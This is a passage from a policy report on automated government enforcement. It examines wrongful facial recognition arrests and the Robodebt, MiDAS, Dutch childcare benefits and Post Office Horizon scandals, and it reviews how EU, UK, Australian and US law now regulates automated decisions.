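Thompson could at least prove his identity on the spot. The worst documented errors come from retrospective facial recognition, in which police search a database for a face from a past crime. When they act on a match, it may be their main reason for believing the person was at the scene.

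In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home for stealing watches from a shop more than a year earlier. That June, The New York Times reported how the police had come to arrest him. A search using a blurred image from the shop's security video had returned his driving licence photograph. According to the search report, the result was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. Detectives then showed the photograph in a line-up to a security contractor, who picked him out although she had only watched the same video and had not witnessed the theft.

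The line-up added almost no independent evidence. A face search picks out whoever in the database looks most like the person in the video, so an innocent man it returns will probably look like the thief to a human as well. Large databases make this worse. If software wrongly matches one pair of faces in 100,000, a search of 10 million photographs will find about 100 lookalikes, whether or not the thief is in the database. The detectives needed evidence unconnected with Williams's face, and could have started by asking where he was on the day of the theft. He spent about 30 hours in custody.

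Three years later the same force arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a face match and another line-up. She was eight months pregnant, and nobody had described the carjacker as pregnant. In January 2025 the Washington Post counted at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after face matches, and found that officers had often skipped basic steps such as checking an alibi. The officers had the power to reject the matches, and in many cases had days or weeks to do so, but they treated a lead as an identification and stopped looking.

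British police make more than 300,000 retrospective facial recognition searches a year, and a 2026 inspection found some of the same habits. Investigators did not always look for supporting evidence before acting on a possible match, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. The Home Office published a survey of 779 users of the national police database alongside the inspection. A match does not meet the legal standard for identifying someone, but roughly a third of officers thought it did or were unsure. Nearly two thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. The survey reached only 13% of eligible users, so it may not be representative.

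Big Brother Watch, in its summary of the inspection, says some officers treated the software's scores as entirely accurate. It names Alvi Choudhury, whom police held for nine hours, as an earlier example of a wrongful arrest, and mentions a roofer from Harlesden, London, who ended up in court.

### A fine for scratching his head

A single photograph can mislead both the software that checks it for a traffic offence and the person who reviews it. Dutch and Belgian newspapers reported in early 2024 that Tim Hansen had been fined €380 in the Netherlands for using a phone while driving. A roadside camera took the picture, software flagged it and an official confirmed the offence. Hansen said that he had been scratching his head and that his hand was empty.

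The reviewer saw the same frame as the software, which showed a hand held near an ear as if making a call. Looking more carefully might have helped, but a second or two of video would have helped more. Reviewers should also reject a case if they can't see a phone in the picture, since the authority has to prove that there was one. Baltimore's reviewers had less excuse, because they had video of the stationary car.

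### When review has worked

Modesto's officer had about 40 cases to get through in a few hours, so he could spend several minutes on each. Most of his rejections were for problems anyone could see in a photograph, such as a blurred plate or a large vehicle blocking the line. He could also dismiss a case, which ended it. The Allegheny staff had a harder judgment to make, but they could talk to the caller and consult the family's history. In London, the check that reliably exposed wrong matches took place on the street, where officers could ask for a document or a fingerprint. People had already been stopped by then, but the check prevented an arrest in most cases.

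Some tasks also require skill. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White and colleagues (2015) tested people on the lists of similar faces that face recognition software produces for passport checks. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, while specially trained facial examiners did 20 percentage points better. Experience without feedback is evidently not enough, since a passport officer may never learn which decisions were wrong. The UK's data protection regulator found that the Metropolitan Police did not refresh its training for live facial recognition or officially record who had completed it, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. The regulator still gave the force a "reasonable" rating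 overall.

Agencies should also decide in advance what a reviewer does when unsure. When Romford's officers disagreed, they intervened, so doubt became a reason for a stop. If the result would be a penalty or an arrest, a reviewer in doubt should drop the case unless someone finds independent evidence. A brief request for identification is less serious, and a police force might reasonably accept more uncertainty when looking for a suspected rapist than for a shoplifter.

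An agency can test its reviewers by mixing known wrong matches in with the system's own and counting how many of the planted ones they reject. This would also keep reviewers attentive when genuine errors are rare. At the very least, the agency should publish how often reviewers reject the system's matches. The Metropolitan Police's record for 2026 has columns for faces, alerts and arrests, but none for alerts that an operator rejected.

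## How were faulty systems stopped, and who answered for them?

A reviewer who rejects a wrong match protects one person, but only someone with authority over the whole program can stop the system that produced it. In Fresno, residents complained to council members about automated watering fines, and the council barred the fines within seven months of the pilot. People accused of benefit fraud had much less influence over the officials in charge.

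| | Robodebt | MiDAS fraud findings | Dutch childcare benefits | SyRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | July 2015 | October 2013 | 2013 (risk model) | 2014 |
| First documented warning | Late 2014, government lawyers | April 2015, federal lawsuit | March 2017, internal legal memo | 2014, Council of State |
| End | November 2019 | Autumn 2015 | October 2019 (all-or-nothing repayment) | February 2020 |
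| Time from warning to end | About 5 years | About 6 months | About 2½ years | More than 5 years |
| What ended it | Lawsuits and the Solicitor-General's advice | Agency restored human checks while facing a lawsuit | Highest administrative court changed its position | District court ruling |
| Money repaid or awarded | About A$750 million refunded, plus settlements of A$112 million and A$475 million | About US$21 million refunded, plus a US$20 million settlement | At least €30,000 for each recognised parent | None |
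| Sanctions on individuals | Reprimands, fines or demotions for four serving officials | None known | Ministers resigned, no prosecutions | None known |

The warnings in the table are written objections from lawyers, official bodies or claimants, and other people may have complained earlier. Robodebt and SyRI both drew objections before processing any cases.

### How a legal warning disappeared

The Department of Human Services ran Robodebt, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the benefit rules. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services reviewed the proposal and warned that averaging income might not comply with the law, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. Policy staff added that the resulting debts might be wrong.

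The advice reached ministers in February 2015, when officials told them in a written briefing that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, signed the briefing on 20 February and asked the departments to develop the plan. By 3 March the draft for Cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging and claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

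The legal problem with the Robodebt plan disappeared from the paperwork in eleven days, although the plan itself had not changed. The royal commission found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he knew the plan relied on averaging and did not ask why the objection had gone. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judgment on compensation, sets out this finding (Beach, 2026).

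The Social Services officials were best placed to stop the scheme, but they had dropped their objections because they believed that Human Services had heeded their warning and abandoned averaging. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled them while the Cabinet submission was being prepared.

The government was also counting on the savings, and Morrison had publicly promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Officials who raised the legal problem again would have put those savings at risk.

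### Tribunal rulings that changed one case at a time

People could challenge a debt from the scheme at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed agencies' decisions. Tribunal members began to reject averaging in 2016. On 8 March 2017 one of them, the law professor Terry Carney, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the debts had no legal basis.

In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Bill Shorten, the minister answering for the government, said the tribunal had found the use of averaging wrong in 424 cases. He was attacking his political opponents at the time, but the figure came from the royal commission.

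An agency that loses a case would normally appeal or change its practice, but Human Services accepted each loss and went on averaging other people's income. The tribunal's first-level decisions were not published, whereas an appeal to its second level would have made the cases public, as The Canberra Times reported. By not appealing, the department avoided both publicity and the risk of a more authoritative ruling against it. Giving up a few hundred debts cost it very little in a scheme of this size.

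The head of the department's appeals branch told the royal commission that she had not read one of the key decisions. She had not read the 2014 legal advice either. According to The New Daily (2023), she said her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person, which doesn't sound impossible, though the staff had other work.

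Appeals could not have corrected errors on this scale even if the department had respected every ruling. The tribunal corrected only about 0.05% of them (Bednarz and Zalnieriute, 2023, *Money, Power, and AI*, Part II), because few people had the means to pursue a case that far. Appeals can protect everyone only if the agency applies what it learns from one person's case to the others. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies alert senior officials to significant decisions and that the tribunal's successor publish them.

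### The misled Ombudsman

By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation. The investigation could have stopped the scheme, because the Ombudsman was independent and looking at the whole system. But Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, intentionally misled his office in 2017, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

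Glenn's report accepted the debts as accurate on the information available, so the government could cite an independent review when critics called the scheme unlawful. The royal commission concluded that the departments had obtained the report through deception. It recommended legally requiring department heads to help the Ombudsman and keeping a log of everything departments tell investigators.

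Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, made public criticism harder too. The royal commission found that he had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to distract from the scheme's faults. Anyone thinking of speaking to a journalist could see that the government might respond with details from their file.

In 2018 even the head of Human Services raised doubts with the department's chief lawyer about whether the scheme was lawful, but it continued for another year. Each of these checks relied on the departments to report bad news honestly or to act on it, and they had strong reasons not to.

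### Why lawsuits worked

A court could force the government to defend averaging in public, and its ruling would be hard to limit to one person. The government avoided this at first. When Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, sued in February 2019, officials reduced her debt to zero, which left the court with little to decide. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, brought a similar case, and on 19 November 2019 lawyers began a class action, which was much harder to end by cancelling one debt.

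The Solicitor-General had by then advised that averaging alone could not prove a debt. That same month the government announced it would stop raising debts on this basis. The royal commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017, when its unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent. Beach agreed that continuing after that point was "clearly disreputable".

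### Compensation in Australia

The first class action settlement, in 2021, came to about A$112 million on top of the refunds. The lawyers who negotiated it had not seen many of the documents that the royal commission later made public. Two members of the class then asked to appeal, because the new evidence supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office. To prove it, they would have had to show that officials knew or didn't care that they were acting unlawfully and that people would probably be harmed.

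The government settled before the appeal was heard. It announced in September 2025 that it would pay another A$475 million in compensation, and the Federal Court approved the agreement on 23 June 2026. The government will also pay A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million to run the compensation scheme. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reported about 125,000 registered claimants.

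People can choose between a small fixed payment and an individual assessment:

| | Who can claim | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment, no further proof | People from whom the government took money it was not owed | A$1,750 |
| Fixed payment, with proof of loss | Other people with an averaged debt | A$1,000 |
| Individual assessment | Either group, and close relatives made ill by a death linked to a debt | Up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness, plus other losses |

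The company that financed the appeal gets A$35 million of the compensation. The remaining A$440 million would average about A$3,500 per registered claimant if all were eligible. People who received a letter get nothing if their debts came from income details they supplied themselves.

One member of the class objected that claimants now had to prove harm from a period when they could not afford a doctor, let alone keep records. People had faced a similar problem under Robodebt when they were asked for old payslips. Many can avoid this by taking the fixed payment, which requires no further proof, but the sum is modest. Services Australia lists the fixed payments for between October 2026 and March 2027, and expects the individually assessed payments to start in mid-2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

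The New Daily reports a total cost to the government of more than A$2.4 billion. The cancelled debts and the two settlements add up to roughly that amount, so most of it seems to be money the government had no right to claim.

### Who was punished?

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that the other four people the royal commission had referred to it, including Morrison and the former department head Kathryn Campbell, had not engaged in corrupt conduct as the law defines it. That finding does not amount to approval of what they did, and the royal commission's criticism of Morrison stands.

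Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution as a result. The anti-corruption commission judged there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Its investigation established much more about what happened, but a criminal court could not use some of the most important admissions made during it.

A separate inquiry by the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Four of them still worked in the public service and received penalties ranging from reprimands to demotion. The others had resigned or retired, so the commission could not sanction them. Those who had left included two former heads of Human Services, Campbell and Renée Leon, who had 25 breaches between them, according to ACOSS, which represents Australian welfare charities. Both must disclose the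 findings if they apply for federal government work.

The most senior officials largely escaped formal punishment, and taxpayers paid the compensation. In Beach's view, this was partly because it would have been easy to hold the state liable for what its officials did, but harder to prove what any one official knew. Someone who signs off a program after several others have worked on it can usually blame one of them. The royal commission recommended keeping written legal advice with a proposal all the way to Cabinet, which would make that excuse harder to use.

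### Michigan's route to compensation

Claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in April 2015, and about six months later Michigan stopped issuing fraud findings without a human check. That was quick compared with the other cases, but tens of thousands of people already had findings against them. The agency's review led to refunds of about US$21 million by 2017.

Refunds did not compensate anyone for bankruptcy or months without wages, so another group of claimants sued Michigan in state court. Their case, *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, went to the Michigan Supreme Court twice.

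The first dispute was over when the deadline for filing began to run. Michigan gave people six months to notify the court of a claim, and the agency argued that this period began when it issued the fraud finding. Many people had never seen that finding, so under the agency's argument they could have missed the deadline before they knew about it. In 2019 the court ruled that the period began when the state took their money.

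The second dispute was about whether they could get damages at all. Michigan's constitution bars the state from taking property without due process, which includes proper notice and a chance to respond. But it doesn't specify a remedy for violations, and no statute offered a suitable one. In 2022 the court ruled four to three that people could sue the state for damages.

A US$20 million settlement followed, and a court approved it in 2024 (Dedyaev, 2026, *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*). Divided among the roughly 40,000 people the program had wrongly accused, it would have come to US$500 each, but the case concerned only people whose money the state had taken.

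Claimants also sued agency officials in federal court, along with three companies that had worked on the system: FAST Enterprises, CSG Government Solutions and SAS. American officials are usually immune from such claims unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. In 2019 a federal appeals court refused to dismiss the due process claim against the officials on grounds of immunity, because the right to notice and a hearing had been established for decades and automating the decision had not made it uncertain. The companies' position is harder to assess, since a contractor can argue that it only built what the agency ordered, and the agency can argue that it relied on the contractor's expertise.

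### A government resigns, and parents wait

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority, wrote in an internal memo that the agency had treated a group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. The National Ombudsman reached a similar conclusion in August 2017 after investigating the treatment of 232 families. The agency declined to compensate the families at the time.

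The courts were no quicker. For years the Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted the all-or-nothing repayment rule, and judges repeatedly rejected parents' appeals. In October 2019 it changed its position and allowed the authority to reduce the demand in proportion to the mistake. The statute had not changed, so the court could have adopted this interpretation much earlier, as it later acknowledged.

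Prime minister Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry called the parents' treatment an unprecedented injustice. By resigning, the government clearly acknowledged responsibility, but an election was due two months later. Rutte stayed on as caretaker, won the election, and led the next government. Earlier in January, prosecutors had declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, partly because Dutch law gives state bodies immunity for official tasks. The data protection regulator did fine the authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, but the fine moved money from one part of the state to another.

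The government promised every recognised victim at least €30,000. About 69,000 parents applied before registration closed at the end of 2023, and by 2025 the authority had recognised around 40,000 of them. These numbers are higher than the earlier estimate of parents wrongly accused of fraud because the scheme also covers people harmed by the repayment rule alone. Many were still waiting for a decision on losses above €30,000, because it takes a long time to work out what a family lost through ten years of debt.

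Nobody received compensation for SyRI, and the claimants had not sued for any. In 2014 the Council of State, which advises on draft legislation, had objected that the system could use almost any personal data. Its advice was not binding, and the government went ahead. Six years later the district court made much the same point in a binding ruling.

### What usually brings a system down?

These four cases became famous because they went badly wrong, so they may not be typical. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, looked for every automated public system they could find that governments had paused or cancelled in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. They found 61, more than half of them in policing and justice. Several factors often contributed to the same decision:

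| Factor in the decision | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Officials doubted that the system was effective | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical reporting in the media | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Official concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
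| Company withdrew the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

Doubts about effectiveness were the most common factor, so agencies do sometimes abandon a system because it doesn't work. Nine of the 19 cases counted as "legal action" were city councils banning facial recognition or predictive policing, so the number of systems that claimants stopped in court is probably closer to ten.

Eighteen of the cases were bans on technology that, as far as Redden and colleagues could tell, the authority had not yet adopted. Of the other 43 systems, authorities cancelled 31, or 72%, when they were already in use and affecting people. Seventeen of those 31 had faced critical media coverage, and 18 ended after a legal challenge or government review.

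The list can't show what proportion of faulty systems get cancelled, because few governments published registers of the systems they used. It also relies on public information, which favours cases that journalists noticed, so a bad program that a department quietly switched off after a month might not appear.

Dedyaev compared six American welfare systems and offers an explanation for why systems already in use are hard to change. He scored each one at two or three dates on features such as the quality of appeals and who bears the consequences of a mistake. The systems included MiDAS, the Allegheny child welfare score and a Los Angeles County program that predicts who is at risk of homelessness.

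He describes a ratchet in which agencies have an incentive to make a system stricter, and it usually takes a court, a new law or a scandal to reverse the change. Agencies can easily report money saved or fraud detected in time for the next budget, while a crisis that never happened is hard to count. New York's labour department, for example, claimed to have prevented US$36 billion in unemployment fraud but could not document the figure when the state's auditor asked.

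Los Angeles avoided the problem because its program had no penalties to impose. If the program selects someone by mistake, that person gets help they may not have needed, and the county pays for it. Dedyaev found no shift towards sanctions over four years. He notes that the main experimental evidence on whether the program works had not yet been published.

The theory is plausible, but six cases are a weak test of it, especially because Dedyaev chose them to illustrate different parts of the mechanism and scored them all himself. He also wrongly says that turning MiDAS off took nine years. The automated fraud findings ended in 2015, and most of the nine years were spent obtaining compensation. At one point he attributes MiDAS to the pandemic, which began more than six years after its launch.

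Some agencies have also stopped without being forced. Amsterdam ended its fraud model after a disappointing pilot, and the German state of Baden-Württemberg decided against a predictive policing program after commissioning an independent evaluation. Both had their systems tested before they depended on them, and their officials could stop without admitting to years of unlawful decisions. In Australia, by contrast, every month of delay had by 2017 increased the number of debts that the government would have to repay if it admitted the mistake.

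### When a court presumes that the computer is right

Lawsuits ended Robodebt and SyRI, but a court can also protect faulty software by assuming that it works. The best-known example is Horizon, the accounting software that the British Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999. Horizon recorded transactions and calculated how much cash a branch should have. It was not an enforcement system, because it did not look for offences or impose penalties. The Post Office treated its figures as proof that money was missing, then demanded repayment or brought prosecutions.

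The law made those figures hard to challenge. Until 2000, anyone in England and Wales who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended abolishing this requirement. Computers had become so common that proving each one reliable was a burden, and the Commission thought most faults would be obvious. After Parliament repealed the requirement, courts presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence otherwise.

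The prosecution still had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so the presumption did not formally reverse the burden of proof. In practice it came close:

1. Horizon showed that a branch should hold, say, £40,000 more than was in the safe.
2. The prosecutor presented the figure, and the court presumed that Horizon had calculated it correctly.
3. The sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, had to produce some evidence that it might be wrong.
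4. The error logs and technical records that could provide such evidence belonged to the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu.
5. Without those records, the sub-postmaster could only deny taking the money, as a thief would.

Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, told a jury in 2010 that she had not stolen £74,000 and that Horizon might be at fault. Her defence repeatedly asked for more of the technical records. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

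Software works most of the time, which makes the presumption seem sensible, but rare errors can still make up a large share of the accusations, as they do in face matching. Suppose there are 12,000 branches, and each year a fault creates a large false shortfall in one branch in 1,000. Twelve innocent people a year then appear to have lost money. If 12 others steal that year, half of the people with large shortfalls are innocent.

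More than 900 people were convicted in cases connected with Horizon between 1999 and 2015, most of them after prosecutions by the Post Office. In 2019, 555 sub-postmasters won a High Court case in which the judge found that faults in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. Most of the £57.75 million settlement went on the costs of the litigation. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in May 2024, and by mid-2025 compensation had passed £1 billion.

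Parliament did not change the presumption when it quashed the convictions. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to reform it, and particularly on how to treat complex software differently from simple devices such as breathalysers. Going back to the old requirement to prove that the computer was working properly would be excessive for every text message and till receipt. A better rule would apply the presumption only after the party relying on the software had disclosed its known faults, test results and records of changes. An agency that keeps such records could produce them easily, and one that doesn't has little basis for asking a court to trust the software.

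## What does the law now require of automated enforcement?

The presumption that a computer works properly matters only once a case reaches court. Most newer laws apply earlier, by limiting what a machine may decide alone, banning some uses or requiring agencies to disclose what their programs do. Nearly all of them came after Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch childcare system had done their damage, so those cases are a good test of what the laws would change.

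### Europe's rule on decisions made without a person

The European Union's main rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 and doesn't mention AI. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. The exceptions are explicit consent, decisions necessary for a contract, and decisions authorised by a law that includes suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most for enforcement because it lets a parliament authorise fully automated decisions about fines or debts. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police and prosecutors.

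Article 22 would have covered Robodebt, since no official looked at an ordinary case before the debt notice went out. But the Australian government would have had a ready answer. Since 2001 its social security law had let the head of the department use computer programs to make any decision an official could make, according to OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*. (OAIC is the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which regulates privacy and access to government information.)

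That permission to automate decisions settled who could make them, but not what counted as proof of a debt. BTW Media, in an analysis of the scheme, warns against treating such permission as a substitute for meeting the legal conditions for a decision. A right to human review would have helped some people, but the department could have kept averaging everyone else's income.

An agency might also try to avoid Article 22 by having an official approve whatever the machine produces. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA only calculated scores, and banks decided whether to lend. The court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it.

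By that reasoning, a fraud score could be a decision even when an official signs the letter. The Dutch tax authority could withhold childcare payments from the applicants its model ranked highest, which is serious for a family that depends on the money. Rotterdam's model is a harder case because a request for bank statements may not affect someone seriously enough for the score to count as a decision.

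An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the court ruled that the customer could demand a comprehensible explanation of which personal data the program had used and how. Handing over a formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a regulator or court must see the material and decide what to disclose.

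### What the AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI outright, and these bans have applied since February 2025. One banned use is social scoring, which means rating people over time on their behaviour or personal characteristics and then treating them badly in an unrelated context or out of proportion to what they did.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, an agency would break the ban if it predicted benefit fraud from facts with no apparent connection to fraud, such as a spouse's nationality or someone's social media activity. Rotterdam's model comes close to this because it used caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Amsterdam's model used facts such as assets and previous benefits, which are much easier to defend.

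The Act also forbids using AI to predict, solely from profiling or a personality assessment, that someone will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. This ban would not cover much welfare scoring, because forgetting to report a new flatmate breaks the benefit rules but is often not a crime.

Live facial recognition gets the most detailed treatment. Police may use it in public places only to:

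- find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction or trafficking
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- locate suspects in listed serious crimes, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

An EU country must pass its own law before its police can use live facial recognition in public. A court or independent authority must then approve each use, although in an emergency the police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours. In London, by contrast, a senior police officer can authorise a deployment. An EU police force also couldn't scan a shopping street for everyone wanted by the courts, because many would be wanted for lesser offences.

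The Act excludes systems used exclusively for national security. China described its campaign in Xinjiang as counter-terrorism, and a European government with similar aims could try to claim the exclusion on the same grounds. The European Convention on Human Rights, which was the basis for the ruling against SyRI, would still apply.

### Duties postponed to December 2027

The Act imposes duties instead of bans on most enforcement. It classes many police uses of AI as high-risk, along with systems that public bodies use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. The duties were to start in August 2026, but an amendment that July postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards for complying with them were late. Systems that public authorities already use may have until August 2030.

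Several of the duties address faults in the early systems. Training data must be sufficiently representative, which would have been difficult to claim of Rotterdam's data, since it included only 52 people under 27. Many public bodies must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. People can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them.

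When a system identifies someone by their face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The police in Romford had no such rule. However, EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police if they consider the two-person check disproportionate.

The Act also prohibits police from basing a decision that harms someone solely on a search of stored images. This might not have protected Robert Williams in Detroit, because the detectives could have cited their line-up as additional evidence, even though it relied on the same video.

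### Would Robodebt count as AI?

Robodebt would almost certainly have been too simple to count as an AI system under the AI Act. The Act defines an AI system as one that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Its introductory text excludes systems that only follow rules defined solely by people. The Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, also exclude basic data processing and simple predictions, such as using a past average as an estimate. Robodebt compared two totals, averaged one of them and applied a benefit formula.

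The Act covers some programs without machine learning, including systems that reason from knowledge people have encoded. The guidelines mention early expert systems for medical diagnosis. A rule engine that works out its own route through hundreds of legal conditions might therefore qualify, but Robodebt followed a fixed sequence. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the technology lawyer Raymond Sun also says it was "not technically an AI system".

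| System | How it produced its result | AI under the EU's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Written rules and an average | Almost certainly not |
| MiDAS fraud findings | Written rules, as far as is known | Probably not |
| Xinjiang platform's checks on petrol and phones | Mostly if/then conditions | Probably not |
| Rotterdam's fraud model | 500 decision trees fitted to past cases | Yes |
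| London's live facial recognition | Deep learning | Yes |

If both systems had operated in the EU, the Act would have regulated Rotterdam's model but not Robodebt, which affected far more people. This distinction makes some sense because written rules are easier to inspect than learned models, but that was little help to people who had never seen Robodebt's rules. The GDPR would fill part of this gap because it applies to any program that uses personal data to make decisions without human involvement.

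### Australia still has no framework

The Royal Commission made two main recommendations on automation. The first was that the government consider a consistent legal framework under which people would have a clear way to seek review, agencies would explain their systems in plain language, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. The second was for a new or expanded body with the power "to monitor and audit automated decision-making processes", as quoted by iTnews.

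In November 2023 the government agreed, at least in principle, to all 56 of the commission's recommendations, according to the Department of Social Services' *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission*. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024) describes a public consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework, iTnews reported in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. By early November the government had not announced when a draft would appear, according to *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report from Tin Tức.

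Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill in September 2026. According to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require agencies to be open about their use of automation, let people override high-risk decisions and give those affected a fast review. The bill was still before the lower house in November. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports her complaint that the government had implemented neither of the two recommendations.

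Another automated welfare system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, penalises jobseekers who don't meet the conditions of their benefits. Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under Target Compliance Framework* summarises an investigation that found agencies had cancelled payments unlawfully because they had not updated their processes and computers when the law changed. According to *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026), the government confirmed in October 2026 that some of the harshest penalties would resume after a suspension of more than two years, with changes to the software and better training.

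The Ombudsman has also criticised a program that sets older people's funding for care at home. Assessors who interview applicants are not allowed to override its result, even when they think it clinically inappropriate. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* notes that the investigation did not test the program's accuracy. The investigation still found a serious weakness, because nobody who met the applicant could correct a mistake.

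Some of the rules have become stricter. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (March 2026) from OPC, the office that drafts federal laws, says that a system needs express legislative authority before it can make an administrative decision. But express authority can also extend automation to decisions that require judgment. The iTnews article describes a 2026 disability insurance bill that would let computers make "evaluative determinations", including decisions that involve discretion. Chaney's bill would generally prevent this, according to *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a summary on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX.

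### What Australian agencies must disclose from December

From 10 December 2026, Australian government agencies and most larger companies must say more in their privacy policies about programs that make, or substantially contribute to, decisions that significantly affect people. According to Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making*, the policies must disclose the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of decisions the programs make alone, and the kinds they help people make.

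Unlike the AI Act, the duty covers simple rule engines (Carroll & O'Dea, *Is Software Helping Make Decisions About Your Customers Or Staff?*, 2026). Breaching the duty can lead to civil penalties. But it doesn't give people a right to contest a decision or request information about it, and it doesn't require anyone to notify them individually (Allens, *Automated decision making transparency*, 2026).

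If the duty had existed in 2016, the department might have complied by stating that a computer used tax and earnings data to decide on welfare debts. It would not necessarily have had to mention averaging. Mr S, the security guard who confirmed an accurate annual total and got a false debt, could have read the whole policy and still made the same mistake. The Royal Commission's proposal to open the business rules to experts would have been much more useful, because a welfare lawyer could have seen what was wrong with them.

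### Britain permits what it used to prohibit

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with a looser rule, which took effect in February 2026. Previously, an organisation could not make a significant decision about someone without human involvement unless an exception applied. Now it generally can, if it tells the person affected about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information on health or ethnicity.

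Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it, so the safeguards should still apply when an official approves every result without looking. The police can withhold the safeguards when, for example, telling a suspect about the decision would obstruct an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

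The weakness of this approach is that its protections mostly begin after the decision. A system like MiDAS could impose a penalty and leave the accused to object afterward. Someone who missed the original questionnaire might well miss the notice of their right to human intervention too.

### The United States relies on narrower rules

The United States has no general law on automated decisions. Federal agencies follow a White House memorandum of April 2025 on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators and offer a way to appeal. They are supposed to stop using any that don't comply, although officials can grant waivers.

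The memorandum would not have applied to MiDAS, which belonged to a state, or to the Detroit police. Like the EU's Act, it also excludes programs that only follow rules written by people.

An older law, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, does better on that point. It covers certain comparisons of records for federal benefit programmes. Before an agency cuts someone's benefit because of a match, it must generally verify the information independently, notify the person and give them a chance to contest the finding. A similar rule in Australia would have stopped Robodebt from turning an unanswered letter into a debt, whether or not the program was called AI.

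Some states have written equally specific rules. Michigan now forbids its unemployment agency to find fraud based solely on a discrepancy identified by a computer. An employee must examine the facts and independently decide that the violation was intentional. The rule addresses the central fault in MiDAS. More than 30 Michigan legislators sponsored a more ambitious bill in 2021 for an independent audit of the system's code, but it never got out of committee, according to The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023).

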